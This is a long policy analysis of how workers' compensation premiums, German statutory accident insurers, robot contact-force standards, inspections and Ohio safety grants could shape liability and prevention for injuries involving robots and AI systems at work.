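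The case for leaving the cost with the employer is based on how past accidents happened. Most of the robot deaths Layne recorded involved workers near machines that still had power, often during maintenance. The employer decides whether to lock off that power, how fast the line runs and how much training people get. The UNC School of Law post cites arguments that employers should take the lead on robot safety for this reason. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, may not know that a factory uses it for electrical work.

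Lawsuits are also an expensive way to shift the cost of an injury to the developer. In the technician's case, the lawyer gets twice as much as the insurer recovers, even after a clear win. Most claims are far too small to justify a suit. A typical robot injury in Ohio costs a few hundred dollars, which is not worth hiring a software expert to recover. A developer may therefore pay nothing for thousands of bruises and sprains caused by its product, but could owe a large sum for one serious burn.

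Employers can rarely tell from claim records which AI systems injure people, so they can rarely push developers to make safer systems by paying less for the dangerous ones. Making developers liable for injuries does not help much either if they have shifted the cost to their customers by contract.

Giesen divides the cases by how much control the employer has over the robot. Employer immunity works reasonably well when the same firm pays the premiums and can prevent the accident. If legislators introduce strict liability for robots, he thinks a good case exists for applying it in full, without the immunity, where the employer has little influence over how the robot works or how dangerous it is. He would keep the immunity where the employer and its staff constantly shape how the robot works.

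This principle is sensible but hard to apply claim by claim. In the technician's case, the employer controls the diagrams and the training, the developer controls the model, and someone would have to examine the logs to find out which mattered. For a $500 injury, that examination would cost more than the injury itself.

German insurers already use sharing agreements as a cheaper way to handle other kinds of accident. A liability insurer pays a fixed percentage of a social insurer's costs on each eligible claim, up to a limit, without arguing about who was at fault. Accident insurers and AI developers' liability insurers could make similar agreements. At 50 percent, the 20 burns in the invented example would cost the developer's side $500,000 a year, enough to justify the $300,000 repair, and the employers' side would still pay the other half. The percentage would be wrong in many cases, but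 the agreements would cover small claims that never get to court, provided somebody records which product was involved.

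## Whether premiums push employers towards safer AI

When the employer or its insurer bears the cost of an AI injury, premiums could give the employer a reason to choose and run its systems carefully. In theory, a warehouse whose workers keep getting hurt pays a higher premium, which it can lower by slowing the robots down or buying better ones. How much it saves depends on the rating formula used to set the premium.

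### How a premium is built

To calculate a premium, an American insurer first multiplies every $100 of payroll by a class rate, which reflects the average cost of injuries in that kind of work. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of a roofing company that pays $0.75 per $100 for its clerks and $63.17 per $100 for its roofers.

The insurer then multiplies the result by the experience modification, or "mod", which compares the employer's past claims with the average for its size and class. A mod of 1.00 leaves the premium unchanged, 1.25 raises it by 25%, and 0.75 lowers it by 25%.

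NCCI, the National Council on Compensation Insurance, wrote the plan that most states use. Ohio, California and several others have their own. O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues (2024) set out the rules in *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance*, and the formula simplifies to this:

Mod = (Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B) ÷ (E + B)

Suppose a hypothetical Texas warehouse has 500 workers and a payroll of $20 million a year. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Advisory Loss Costs* lists a rate of $0.731 per $100 of payroll for storage warehouses (class 8292) from July 2026, which excludes most of the insurer's expenses. At that rate, the yearly premium is $146,200 before the experience modifier.

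| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| E | Expected losses: what claims would cost an average employer of this class and payroll over three years | $354,000 |
| Ep | Expected primary losses: the part of E that comes from the first $16,000 of each claim | $169,920 |
| Ee | Expected excess losses: the rest of E | $184,080 |
| Ap | Actual primary losses: the first $16,000 of each of the employer's own claims | Depends on its claims |
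| Ae | Actual excess losses: the part of each claim above $16,000, up to a limit of $113,500 per claim | Depends on its claims |
| W | The weight given to excess losses, which generally rises with the size of the employer | 0.31 |
| B | Ballast: a fixed amount that keeps the mod close to 1.00 | $39,480 |

(Ep does not appear in the shortened formula because Ep and Ee add up to E.)

The first $16,000 of each claim counts in full towards an employer's mod, but only 31 percent of the rest does, so the number of claims matters more than their size. In NCCI's example, an employer with ten $5,000 claims gets a much higher mod than a similar employer with one $50,000 claim, because how often people get hurt predicts future costs better than how badly one person was hurt.

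Medical-only claims are the exception. The plan reduces them by 70 percent before they enter the formula, so a $1,000 claim counts as $300.

### When more injuries mean a lower premium

The table puts the average costs of the Ohio robot claims into the Texas formula for the warehouse to give a sense of scale. Ohio would rate those claims differently.

| Type of claim | Average cost | Amount that counts | Extra premium over three years |
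|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-only | $816 | $245 | $273 |
| Lost-time | $47,526 | $25,773 | $28,700 |
| Permanent total disability | $677,737 | $46,225 | $51,500 |

A lost-time claim counts as much as 105 medical-only claims. But because of the limit per claim, an injury that ends someone's working life costs the warehouse less than a tenth of what the insurer pays.

Amazon's robotic sites had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more minor ones than its traditional sites. Now suppose that the warehouse installs robots and its injuries change by the same percentages. Suppose also that every severe injury leads to a lost-time claim and every minor one to a medical-only claim.

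| Over three years | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time claims | 10 | 6 |
| Medical-only claims | 40 | 71 |
| All claims | 50 | 77 |
| Cost of claims | $507,900 | $343,100 |
| Mod | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Yearly premium | $160,800 | $125,700 |

The premium falls by 22 percent even though injuries rise by more than half. That may be reasonable, because four people avoid a serious injury, the claims cost less in total, and many workers would accept a few more sprains in exchange for fewer crushed hands.

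But the premium would stay below its old level well past the point where that defence works. Having avoided four lost-time claims, the warehouse could have up to 421 extra medical-only claims before its mod rose above the old level. The insurer's claim costs would exceed their old level after about 233 extra claims. From there up to 421, the employer would pay a lower premium even though its claims cost the insurer more. Few warehouses would have that many extra injuries, so in practice a rise in minor injuries has almost no effect on the premium.

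Rules published by the Washington State Legislature go further by deducting $4,100 from each medical-only claim, so a $3,000 claim counts as zero. An employer's rating would stay the same no matter how many average robot injuries its workers had.

The result depends on the minor injuries not becoming more serious. Suresh and colleagues report that in Ohio, robot claims for overexertion cost $10,121 on average, nearly twice as much as claims for contact with objects. If just four of the warehouse's 31 extra sprains turned into lost-time claims of average cost, its mod would be 1.12, slightly worse than before the robots came.

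### Surcharges in Germany

German employers also pay according to payroll and the danger of the work. Section 162 of the accident insurance code, SGB VII, requires each commercial Berufsgenossenschaft to add surcharges or grant rebates based on the employer's accidents. The insurer can base these on the number of accidents, their severity, their cost, or a mixture. It may use surcharges alone, according to a ruling published by DGUV (2008), and may ignore costs, according to one summarised by Haufe.

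A case that reached the Bundessozialgericht, reported by DGUV (2020), shows one version at work. The insurer gave each accident points:

- no points if it cost €10,000 or less
- 1 point if it cost more
- 50 further points if it led to a new pension that year and cost more than €10,000
- 100 points for a death

A temporary staffing agency with over 3,000 workers had two accidents that cost more than €10,000 each, and one of them led to a pension. The accidents counted for 52 points. Relative to its premium, this put the agency 27 percent above the average for its type of business. The insurer imposed a surcharge on businesses more than 25 percent above average, so the agency had to pay an extra 5 percent, or €43,352.76.

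Without the pension, the agency would have had two points and no surcharge. It argued that one small pension shouldn't class such a large company as dangerous, but the court upheld the rule because insurers have wide discretion in designing these schemes. A single case can weigh more for a smaller firm. DGUV reports a surcharge of 10 percent, or €22,690.11, for 50 points in a parallel case.

Under rules like these, the warehouse's extra sprains would not count if each cost €10,000 or less. The German scheme therefore has the same weakness as the American one, though it responds more strongly to lasting disability.

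The court also considered whether a staffing agency has enough control over safety at its clients' sites. It accepted that this might be doubtful in some cases, but allowed the insurer to assume that a surcharge would still encourage prevention. A court might reason the same way about an employer that rents a robot and can't change its software. Section 162 lets an insurer leave out accidents that are solely the fault of outsiders, which could cover a developer's faulty update. But the insurer doesn't have to offer this exception, and it wouldn't cover an accident that was partly the employer's fault.

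### Evidence that higher costs reduce injuries

The best-known estimate is in Moore and Viscusi's *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They combined a national household survey with federal records of deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with benefit levels, since higher benefits make each injury more expensive for employers. They concluded that deaths at work would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation.

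Deaths are a good test because employers can rarely hide them, whereas higher benefits encourage workers to report sprains they might have ignored. But the estimate covers the whole system of benefits and doesn't isolate experience rating, and states with generous benefits may differ in other ways that affect safety.

Studies of the first compensation laws disagree. Chelius's *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after American states replaced negligence suits with no-fault benefits. Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose.

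A plausible explanation is that factory owners could put guards on machines, but mine owners could not watch miners scattered through the tunnels. Once injured miners could count on benefits, they had slightly less reason to stop digging and prop the roof. If so, charging the employer works best where the employer controls the danger. A warehouse employer sets the pace of work but usually can't correct the software that steers the robots.

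Ruser's *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985) comes closer to testing the premium itself. Ruser compared manufacturing industries across states and found that higher benefits went with more reported injuries, but less so in industries with larger firms, whose premiums depend more on their own claims. This is consistent with experience rating working, but large firms also differ from small ones in many other ways, such as having safety departments.

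Changes in the law and firm-size thresholds allow cleaner comparisons, although the best ones concern disability insurance, which also covers illness unrelated to work. The Netherlands abolished experience rating for small employers in 2003. In *Assessing the Effects of Disability Insurance Experience Rating* (2016), De Groot and Koning compared these employers with larger ones and estimated that the change led about 7 percent more workers to go onto disability benefits. In Finland, the link between a firm's premiums and its own claims strengthens with firm size between two legal thresholds. In *Does Experience Rating Reduce Sickness and Disability Claims?* (2018), Kyyrä and Paukkeri tested whether the pattern of claims shifted at those thresholds and found little or no effect.

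In *Systematic Review of the Prevention Incentives of Insurance and Regulatory Mechanisms*, Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that fines for safety breaches do. Most of the studies they reviewed are consistent with a modest effect concentrated in large firms, but none of them covered AI.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

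An employer can also lower its premium by keeping injuries out of the claims record. In a survey of Quebec firms for *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*, Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) found that firms with stronger experience rating put more effort into safety, but also more into managing and contesting claims. An insurer therefore can't tell from a fall in claims whether an employer has made work safer or managed and contested claims more aggressively.

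Many work injuries never become claims. Fan and colleagues surveyed workers in Washington State for *Underreporting of Work-Related Injury or Illness to Workers' Compensation* (2006) and found that only about half of those with a work injury or illness had filed a claim. Some of the others surely thought their injuries were too minor to justify the paperwork, so the survey result doesn't show how often employers pressured workers not to file.

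*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors, which OSHA inspects, with medical records from the site's insurance programme. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81 percent of recordable injuries off their logs, against 47 percent for those with a good one. The insurer knew about the missing injuries, but the study still shows that the workplaces with the best records may not be the safest.

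The formula also gives employers a legal incentive to put injured workers on light work rather than leave. If a picker's strained back costs $6,000 in treatment and $4,000 in lost wages, the whole $10,000 counts towards the mod. If the employer instead gives her a desk job at full pay, she has a $6,000 medical-only claim, and only $1,800 of it counts. Light work can help people recover, but an employer may also use it to protect its rating when the worker should be at home.

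If minor injuries were counted in full, a rise in sprains after a firm installs robots would show up in its premium, but employers would also have more reason to hide such injuries. NCCI explains that the 70 percent reduction exists to discourage employers from paying small claims themselves without telling the insurer.

### Why the incentive is weaker for AI

Even a large cut in the mod may save an employer much less than faster work does. In the warehouse example, cutting the mod from 1.10 to 0.86 saves about $35,000 a year, while software that makes pickers 1 percent faster saves about $200,000 in wages for the same work. A manager who compares the two numbers will not slow the robots down to keep the premium low. Self-insured firms have a stronger incentive to prevent injuries because they bear the full cost of each claim, but they also gain from speed.

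Premiums also depend on payroll, so if robots let a warehouse halve its staff, its premium before the experience modifier is applied halves too, even if each remaining worker is just as likely to get hurt. The employer may then wrongly conclude that the robots made the work safer.

**Small employers** get hardly any incentive. Texas applies experience rating only once an employer's premium reaches $10,000 over two years, or an average of $5,000 a year. An eight-person machine shop there with a payroll of $400,000 would pay about $2,500 a year before the insurer's expenses, so its mod would stay at 1.00 even if a robot arm crushed someone's hand.

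A machine shop with 30 workers and a $1.5 million payroll would qualify, but the formula gives little weight to its record. One average lost-time robot claim would cost the shop about $10,800 in extra premium over three years, less than a quarter of the $47,526 the insurer pays. For the 500-person warehouse, the extra premium would be about 60 percent of the insurer's payment.

Charging a small firm the full cost of an accident would defeat the purpose of insurance, because a shop of 30 people may go years without an accident and then have one through bad luck. SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, from Oregon's state-chartered insurer, describes proposed changes that, other things being equal, would give even less weight to the records of small employers and more to those of large ones. This should make premiums more accurate, but small firms would have even less to gain from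 buying a safer robot.

**The delay** is long by the standards of software. The mod normally uses the three policy years before the most recent one. If the warehouse's policy runs from January 1 and the robots arrive at the start of 2026, their first year of claims affects the premium in 2028, 2029 and 2030. The mod would fall from 1.10 to about 1.02 in 2028, 0.94 in 2029 and 0.86 in 2030. By then the developer may have replaced the robots' software many times. If an employer switched to a safer system in 2027, claims from the old one would still affect its premium in 2030.

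Class rates can't fill the gap, because they group employers by type of business. The Texas tables give one rate for storage warehouses, whether workers walk the aisles or robots bring them the shelves. If robots change injury costs across the whole class, the rate will eventually change for every employer in it. A warehouse without robots could then pay more because of its competitors' accidents, or less because of their improvements.

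Insurers can't easily set a separate rate for each AI system either, because claims rarely record which system was in use. A new system has no claims history, and by the time it has enough claims to set a reliable rate, the version that caused them may no longer be in use.

Developers pay none of these premiums. O'Brien and colleagues state that, with a few exceptions such as fraudulent claims, a loss counts against the employer "regardless of whether the risk was responsible for the accident" ("the risk" is insurers' term for the insured employer). If an update makes every robot of one model turn too early, each customer's rating worsens because of a fault it could not have prevented. The developer pays only if someone recovers the money from it.

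Premiums can encourage safer AI because the employer chooses which system to buy. A large employer with a bad claims record can demand that the supplier fix the system, or change suppliers. An eight-person shop lacks the claims record and bargaining power to do the same.

### Possible remedies

Chris Raimondo of EY told Snape that insurers may need separate risk pools for workplaces run by people, hybrid workplaces and fully autonomous ones. A warehouse without robots would then no longer share a rate with one full of them.

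But small pools produce erratic prices. Robot claims in Ohio total about $415,000 in an average year, which is less than the average cost of a single permanent total disability claim. A "hybrid" pool would also combine welders who work beside robot arms with accountants who use chatbots, though their injuries are very different. A fully autonomous workplace has few workers to insure. Pools based on the task and the type of machine would make more sense, but they would be even smaller.

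Insurers could instead base premiums on how the machines behave. Raimondo points to vehicle insurance whose price depends on whether a person or the software is driving. A workers' compensation insurer could similarly use a robot's record of emergency stops and near misses, which would cut the delay from years to weeks. But employers might respond by making the sensors less sensitive, and near-miss data could easily become another way to monitor workers.

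Premium discounts for certified systems would reward employers when they bought the safer product, without the wait for claims. Faioli proposes that Italy and other countries give tax breaks to employers that invest in AI safety systems, and lighter procedures to those that use certified ones. A premium discount would apply the same idea through the insurer.

The main objection is that a certificate describes a product as tested, while injuries depend on how an employer sets it up. A certified robot with a badly placed scanner can still hit someone, and a later update may change how it moves. The discount would also reward firms that would have bought the certified system anyway. A 5 percent discount would save the 30-person machine shop only about $475 a year, probably too little to determine which robot it buys.

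German law offers a better model. Section 162 also allows insurers to reward employers for effective prevention measures. The rules of VBG, which insures offices and many service businesses, extend these rewards to measures against mental strain. An insurer could pay a warehouse for capping the pace that its software sets, or a call centre for switching off constant monitoring. The reward would depend on the measure rather than on claims, so the employer would not have to wait for claims data and would gain nothing by hiding claims. Someone would have to check that the cap stayed in place and that it worked.

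None of these remedies applies to the developer. A scheme could charge developers a contribution for each robot or licence used at work, and adjust it to the injuries in which their products were involved. One machine shop has too few injuries to judge a robot by, but the scheme could use the combined record of 5,000 shops that have the same model. A dangerous model would also cost more to buy, even for an eight-person shop.

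Developers would object that being involved in an injury is not the same as causing it. A popular system would appear in many claims because many people use it, so the scheme would have to measure injuries per hour of use. It would also have to decide what to charge the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that a technician consults about a live circuit, and how to collect from a foreign developer or one that gives its model away. Developers that already face product liability suits would pay twice for some injuries. They would probably ask for protection from those suits in return for paying into the scheme, the same bargain employers received a century ago.

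## Whether accident insurers can set safety rules for AI

Premiums change only after somebody gets hurt, but German accident insurers can also act earlier. Under sections 14 to 19 of the accident insurance code, SGB VII, they write binding safety rules, inspect workplaces and order employers to make changes. They also test equipment and fund research. A private American insurer can advise its customers, charge them more or refuse to cover them, but it can't fine them or shut down a machine.

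### Why an insurer might make good rules

If a robot crushes a 30-year-old's hand, her Berufsgenossenschaft may have to pay her a pension for decades. Unlike a separate government inspectorate, it therefore has a financial reason to prevent such accidents. It also receives accident reports from thousands of employers, so it can investigate a pattern that a single machine shop would never notice, provided the reports identify the robot.

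The insurers' duty to prevent harm is wider than their duty to pay for it. Section 14 covers work-related health hazards in general, as well as accidents and occupational diseases. A German insurer could therefore act against call-centre software that flags every pause, although it would have less money at stake because a worker who became depressed would probably get no compensation.

Employers and workers normally have equal votes in the assembly that adopts an insurer's rules, so the people who decide know the industry. The insurer can research a hazard, write the rule and check whether firms follow it.

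A Berufsgenossenschaft has a weaker financial incentive to prevent injuries than it might seem, because it has no competitors and can raise its members' contributions when claims go up. Employers also hold half the votes and may resist a rule that slows production. Still, a private insurer has even less reason to fund research that takes five years to bring any benefit, because it could lose the customer at the next renewal.

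### From draft to fine

The binding rules are called accident prevention regulations. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, its expert committees draft them with the help of its lawyers, and the federal labour ministry or a state authority must approve them. An older account from the publisher ecomed-Storck describes an extra step, in which the ministry checks a model draft with the German states and sends the insurers a preliminary approval.

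Each insurer's assembly then votes on the regulation. For example, a fire service insurer's assembly adopted general safety rules on December 17, 2002 (Feuerwehr-Unfallkasse NRW, *Unfallverhütungsvorschrift „Allgemeine Vorschriften“*, 2003). Once published, a regulation binds the insurer's member firms and the workers it insures.

Suppose a Berufsgenossenschaft wants to limit the picking pace that warehouse software may set. KANBrief's *The rules and regulations of the German Social Accident Insurance institutions* (2012) explains that insurers may issue a regulation only if it is necessary for prevention and state safety law has left a gap, for example because a hazard is too specific to one industry for state rules to cover. The insurer could argue that picking pace is such a hazard, but the ministry might refuse to approve the rule on the grounds that employers already have a general duty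 to assess the risks of work.

The insurers have more freedom with non-binding documents. They publish "rules", which only recommend ways to meet an employer's duties, and "informations", which give practical advice. Any insurer can issue an information on its own, without the formal procedure. Employers may ignore the advice if they protect workers some other way.

Insurers' inspectors enforce the binding regulations. Construction inspectors also make unannounced visits, which a contributor to DGUV Forum (2023) calls indispensable. An inspector can order a specific measure, and the order takes effect at once if the danger is imminent (DGUV Forum, *Zwangs- und Bußgeld*). Breaking a regulation or ignoring an enforceable order can lead to a fine of up to €10,000.

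For a large warehouse, that fine is small compared with the money it can make from faster picking. An order to switch off the robots would cost it far more than the fine. The inspector doesn't need a rule about AI to issue such an order, because section 19 allows orders against any particular danger to life or health. A robot arm that swings across a walkway can be such a danger whether a neural network or an ordinary program moves it.

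### How hard a robot may hit someone

The insurers' largest contribution to robot safety came from research on robots that work beside people without a cage, not from their power to make binding rules. Such a robot will eventually bump into someone, so its designers need to know how hard a bump is acceptable.

DGUV funded a study at the University of Mainz to find out when pressure starts to hurt, and its research institute, IFA, contributed to the measuring method. The researchers pressed a small blunt probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and slowly increased the pressure. The volunteers signalled when it became painful.

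In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used the results in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The specification sets each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of them would have felt some pain at the limit. A robot that complies can therefore still cause pain, but pain normally starts well before injury.

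The specification also limits the total force on each region of the body. These limits closely follow recommendations that IFA published in 2009, which were based on earlier injury research. The limits are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise.

| Where the robot touches | Pressure limit if it traps the person | Force limit if it traps the person | Force limit for a brief bump |
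|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | None given, because robots should avoid the face |
| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Forearm muscle | 180 N/cm² | 160 N | 320 N |
| Back of the weaker hand | 190 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Shin | 220 N/cm² | 130 N | 260 N |

A newton (N) is a unit of force, and 140 N is about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. The force and pressure limits for a bump are twice those for a trapped hand because a person who is bumped can move away.

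The robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A gripper with a sharp edge might touch only a quarter of a square centimetre of skin. In a bump against the back of the hand, it would reach the pressure limit at 95 N, about a third of the force limit. Rounding the edge might allow the robot to move faster.

The specification includes a formula for estimating a safe speed before anyone builds the installation:

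v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, F is the force limit for a bump, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The symbol μ combines the effective masses of the body part, m₁, and the robot, m₂, so that 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

For a robot arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load, the specification adds half the mass of the moving parts to the load, which gives an effective mass of 15 kilograms. The arm is allowed to hit a hand, which has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, at up to about 1.3 metres per second. For the chest, at 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. The force limit is the same in both cases, but the chest is heavier and isn't pushed aside as easily as the hand, so it absorbs more of the energy.

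### Measuring the contact

A workplace then has to check the real installation. It starts by listing every place where the robot could hit or trap someone, such as between the gripper and a table. A technician puts a measuring instrument in each place. The instrument contains a force sensor, a spring as stiff as the body part at risk, and a rubber pad that imitates soft tissue. A pressure-sensitive film on top shows where the pressure is concentrated.

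The technician runs the robot at its normal speed with its normal tool and load. The force in the first half second counts as a bump, and any force that continues after that counts as trapping. If either is too high, the firm can slow the robot, pad the gripper or move the table to leave more room, and then it measures again. A new tool or a heavier load also requires a new measurement.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and added the specification's material on contact limits and measurements to the part about complete installations. The new edition refers to collaborative "applications" instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

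ISO standards are voluntary but influential. When the EU formally recognises a standard, a machine built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Employers and inspectors also use standards to judge what is safe. The insurers' research therefore reached factories in many countries without any German accident prevention regulation. However, sixteen years passed between IFA's recommendations and the 2025 standard.

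Contact limits are useful for AI because they work whatever the AI does. A learned program can choose a robot's path while a separate, conventional controller caps its speed and force. As long as the robot can't hit anyone too hard, nobody has to explain why the program chose a particular path.

Some hazards have no such simple physical limit. A mobile robot broke the picker's wrist, and separate standards cover driverless vehicles. A limit on force would not prevent an injury caused by an AI assistant wrongly calling a circuit safe, because the assistant applies no force.

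### Machine learning in safety functions

It is harder to decide whether AI itself may be used to protect people. A conventional light curtain, for example, stops a press when a hand breaks a beam of light. A camera with machine learning could recognise the hand instead, and might work better outdoors, where rain or dust can trigger false alarms in conventional sensors. But it might miss a hand in an unusual glove.

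Marcel Beckers explains in DGUV Forum (2025) that the usual methods can't rigorously prove such a system safe. Tiny changes in the surroundings can alter its decision, nobody can test every situation, and it is often unclear how a neural network reached its answer.

Robot safety functions commonly have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. This limit mainly concerns hardware faults, but if an AI camera had to meet it too, a maker relying on testing alone would need about three million hours of tests without a single dangerous failure to be 95 percent confident that the camera did. That would take 342 years with one camera, or 125 days with a thousand. The test conditions would have to resemble those in the factory where the camera is used, and the results might no longer count after the model is updated.

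German test bodies, including IFA, have a test principle, GS-BAU-70, for assistance systems, which help a machine's operator or counteract mistakes. It was not written specifically for AI. An assistance system may warn people or stop the machine, but it doesn't count towards the protection that the machine is legally required to have. A factory that adds an AI camera to its press must therefore keep the light curtain.

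This is a sensible compromise, because the factory keeps the old protection if the camera fails. The main danger is that workers rely on the camera and become careless. There is some evidence of this from cars. DGUV Forum's *Digitalisierung und KI im Arbeitsschutz* (2026) cites a study that linked ordinary cruise control to a 12 percent higher accident risk and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, to a 1.8 percent higher risk. Drivers with the adaptive version had set it well above the speed limit. Factory workers may behave differently, but an insurer should check this before it recommends such a camera.

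In the same issue, Svenja Granderath of BGHM, the Berufsgenossenschaft for wood and metal, concludes that for now AI can support safety functions but not replace them. DGUV's test bodies have also written general principles for assessing AI, DGUV Test Information 5, which could become the basis for future tests. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, published a technical report on AI and functional safety in 2024 and were still working on a more detailed specification in early 2026.

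IFA also has a competence centre for AI and big data, which Klüser describes as a service that helps accident insurers plan and carry out AI projects and answers questions from politicians and researchers. The centre does not license AI systems. Klüser also wants inspectors and test bodies to learn more about AI, which seems overdue. In a 2025 BGHM survey of 277 workplace safety specialists, only 31.5 percent reported some use of AI in their own work, and another 7.9 percent reported heavy use. People who rarely use AI may find it hard to judge whether a supplier's claims about it are plausible.

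None of these documents is binding, and the German insurers do not appear to have issued an accident prevention regulation specifically about AI. Older regulations still cover some AI accidents. The insurers' regulation on electrical equipment requires a circuit to be dead before normal work on it starts, and checking for voltage is one of the standard steps. If the technician with the burned hand worked in Germany, his employer could not use the AI assistant's answer as a reason to tell him to skip that check.

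### Whether inspections reduce injuries

A safety rule does little good if employers ignore it, so it matters whether inspections work. The best evidence comes from California, where the safety regulator used to choose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

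Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a similar effect for a federal programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or about 9 percent, over five years. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to visit.

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. This supports giving German insurers the power to fine employers, and suggests that advice from a private insurer may do little to prevent injuries.

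These studies concern government inspectors, not insurers, and most of the injuries were ordinary ones. An inspector can see a missing fence or a worker inside a robot's cage with the power on, which is how many of the robot deaths in Layne's study happened, but nobody can see during a visit that a vision model fails to detect one hand in ten thousand. Inspections will probably prevent many robot injuries, but few caused by the AI itself, unless inspectors also examine logs and test records.

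The German construction insurer BG BAU has started using AI to identify building firms that need help with prevention, and DGUV Forum reports an estimate that this will save €250 million over the coming years. Seven Berufsgenossenschaften are also developing an assistant that turns an inspector's spoken notes into a report, which could cut the time for paperwork from 30 minutes to five. Both figures are projections, though the American results make the first plausible. The assistant will prevent injuries only if inspectors spend the saved time on more or better visits.

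### Paying for safer machines in Ohio

Ohio's public insurer also offers safety intervention grants, which pay two to four dollars for every dollar an employer spends on safety equipment, up to $40,000. The maximum grant is 84 times what the 30-person machine shop would save in a year from a 5 percent discount on its premium.

In *Case studies of robots and automation as health/safety interventions*, Lowe, Hayden and colleagues (2022) reviewed 63 of these grants. Seventeen paid towards industrial robots, 29 towards computer-controlled cutting and machining equipment, and 17 towards other automated systems. The employers spent about $12.3 million in total, of which the insurer paid $2.4 million.

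A snack food company bought a robot to put bags into boxes after its packers had filed claims for carpal tunnel syndrome, inflamed tendons and sprains. Assessors scored the job before and after the change for awkward postures, repetitive movements and similar strains. The score for arms and hands fell from 14 to 4, and the score for backs and legs from 10 to 2.

Nearly all the employers reported some improvement, and 76 percent said productivity rose. But only 33 of the 63 cases, including six of the robots, had comparable scores from before and after. Robots seemed to reduce physical strain less than the other machines did. Nobody has shown how well the scores predict injuries, so a fall from 14 to 4 doesn't mean injuries fell by the same proportion.

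The employers wrote the reports themselves and may have wanted to please the agency that had given them money. None reported that workers disliked the new machine. About a fifth of grant recipients were left out because their final reports were missing or incomplete, and firms with disappointing machines may have been less willing to finish their reports. Ten applications did mention new hazards, mostly ones that required extra guards.

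The evidence on claims comes from a broader study, *The effectiveness of insurer-supported safety and health engineering controls* (Wurzelbacher et al., 2014), which followed 468 Ohio employers that received grants for all kinds of equipment. Among the workers who used it, claims fell 66 percent and the cost per worker fell 81 percent.

Selection may explain part of these very large effects. Suppose that claims at small shops occur purely by chance, at an average of 0.4 per shop every two years, and that only shops with at least one claim in the past two years can get a grant. The shops that qualify will have averaged 1.2 claims. Over the next two years their average will return to 0.4, a fall of 67 percent, even if the new equipment does nothing.

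Ohio's programme was less selective than that. In 32 of the 63 automation cases, the affected workers had no claims at all in the two years before the grant. But employers that joined the programme tended to have slightly more claims than similar firms, and the eligibility rules changed over time. The grants probably prevented some injuries, though likely fewer than 66 percent. An insurer could measure the effect by awarding some grants by lottery when too many employers apply.

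The Ohio cases are also weak evidence about AI. They date from 2003 to 2016, and most of the machines repeated programmed movements. The machines helped by taking over strenuous tasks, so an insurer that paid for monitoring software or an AI assistant could not expect the same result.

Ohio also has specific safety requirements of its own. If an employer breaks one and a worker is injured as a result, the worker can get an additional award of 15 to 50 percent of the maximum weekly benefit, which the employer must pay itself. This is a stronger incentive than a small rise in premiums, but only if a specific requirement covers the machine.

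### Employers, developers and updates

German accident insurers can regulate the firms they insure, but not the products those firms buy. A robot developer belongs to a Berufsgenossenschaft (a statutory accident insurer) only as the employer of its own staff. If its robots keep injuring people at customers' workplaces, the customers' insurers can order the customers to stop using the robots but can't order the developer to correct the software.

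EU law limits what accident insurers can require in the design of machines. A machine that meets the EU's safety requirements can be sold throughout the EU, and a member state may not demand a different design, though it can still regulate how people use the machine. An insurer could therefore require a warehouse to keep workers out of the robots' lanes, but could not require every robot sold in Germany to have a second scanner.

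Insurers still have some influence over developers. They sit on standards committees, their test bodies certify products, and they can sue for the cost of injuries. If inspectors told fifty customers to switch off the same function, the developer would probably fix it quickly.

Software updates also pose a problem, because a developer might replace a robot's route-planning software a month after an inspector approves its safety measures. The EU's new Machinery Regulation treats some digital changes as a "substantial modification", which can require a new safety assessment. But this covers only changes that the manufacturer had not planned for and that create or increase a risk in a way that requires new protective measures, so routine updates may well fall outside it.

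An insurer could deal with this by requiring employers to record software versions, repeat the contact measurements after relevant updates and keep the old version until they have done so. This would work for a robot that the employer controls, but not for a cloud-based assistant if the developer changes the model overnight for all its customers.

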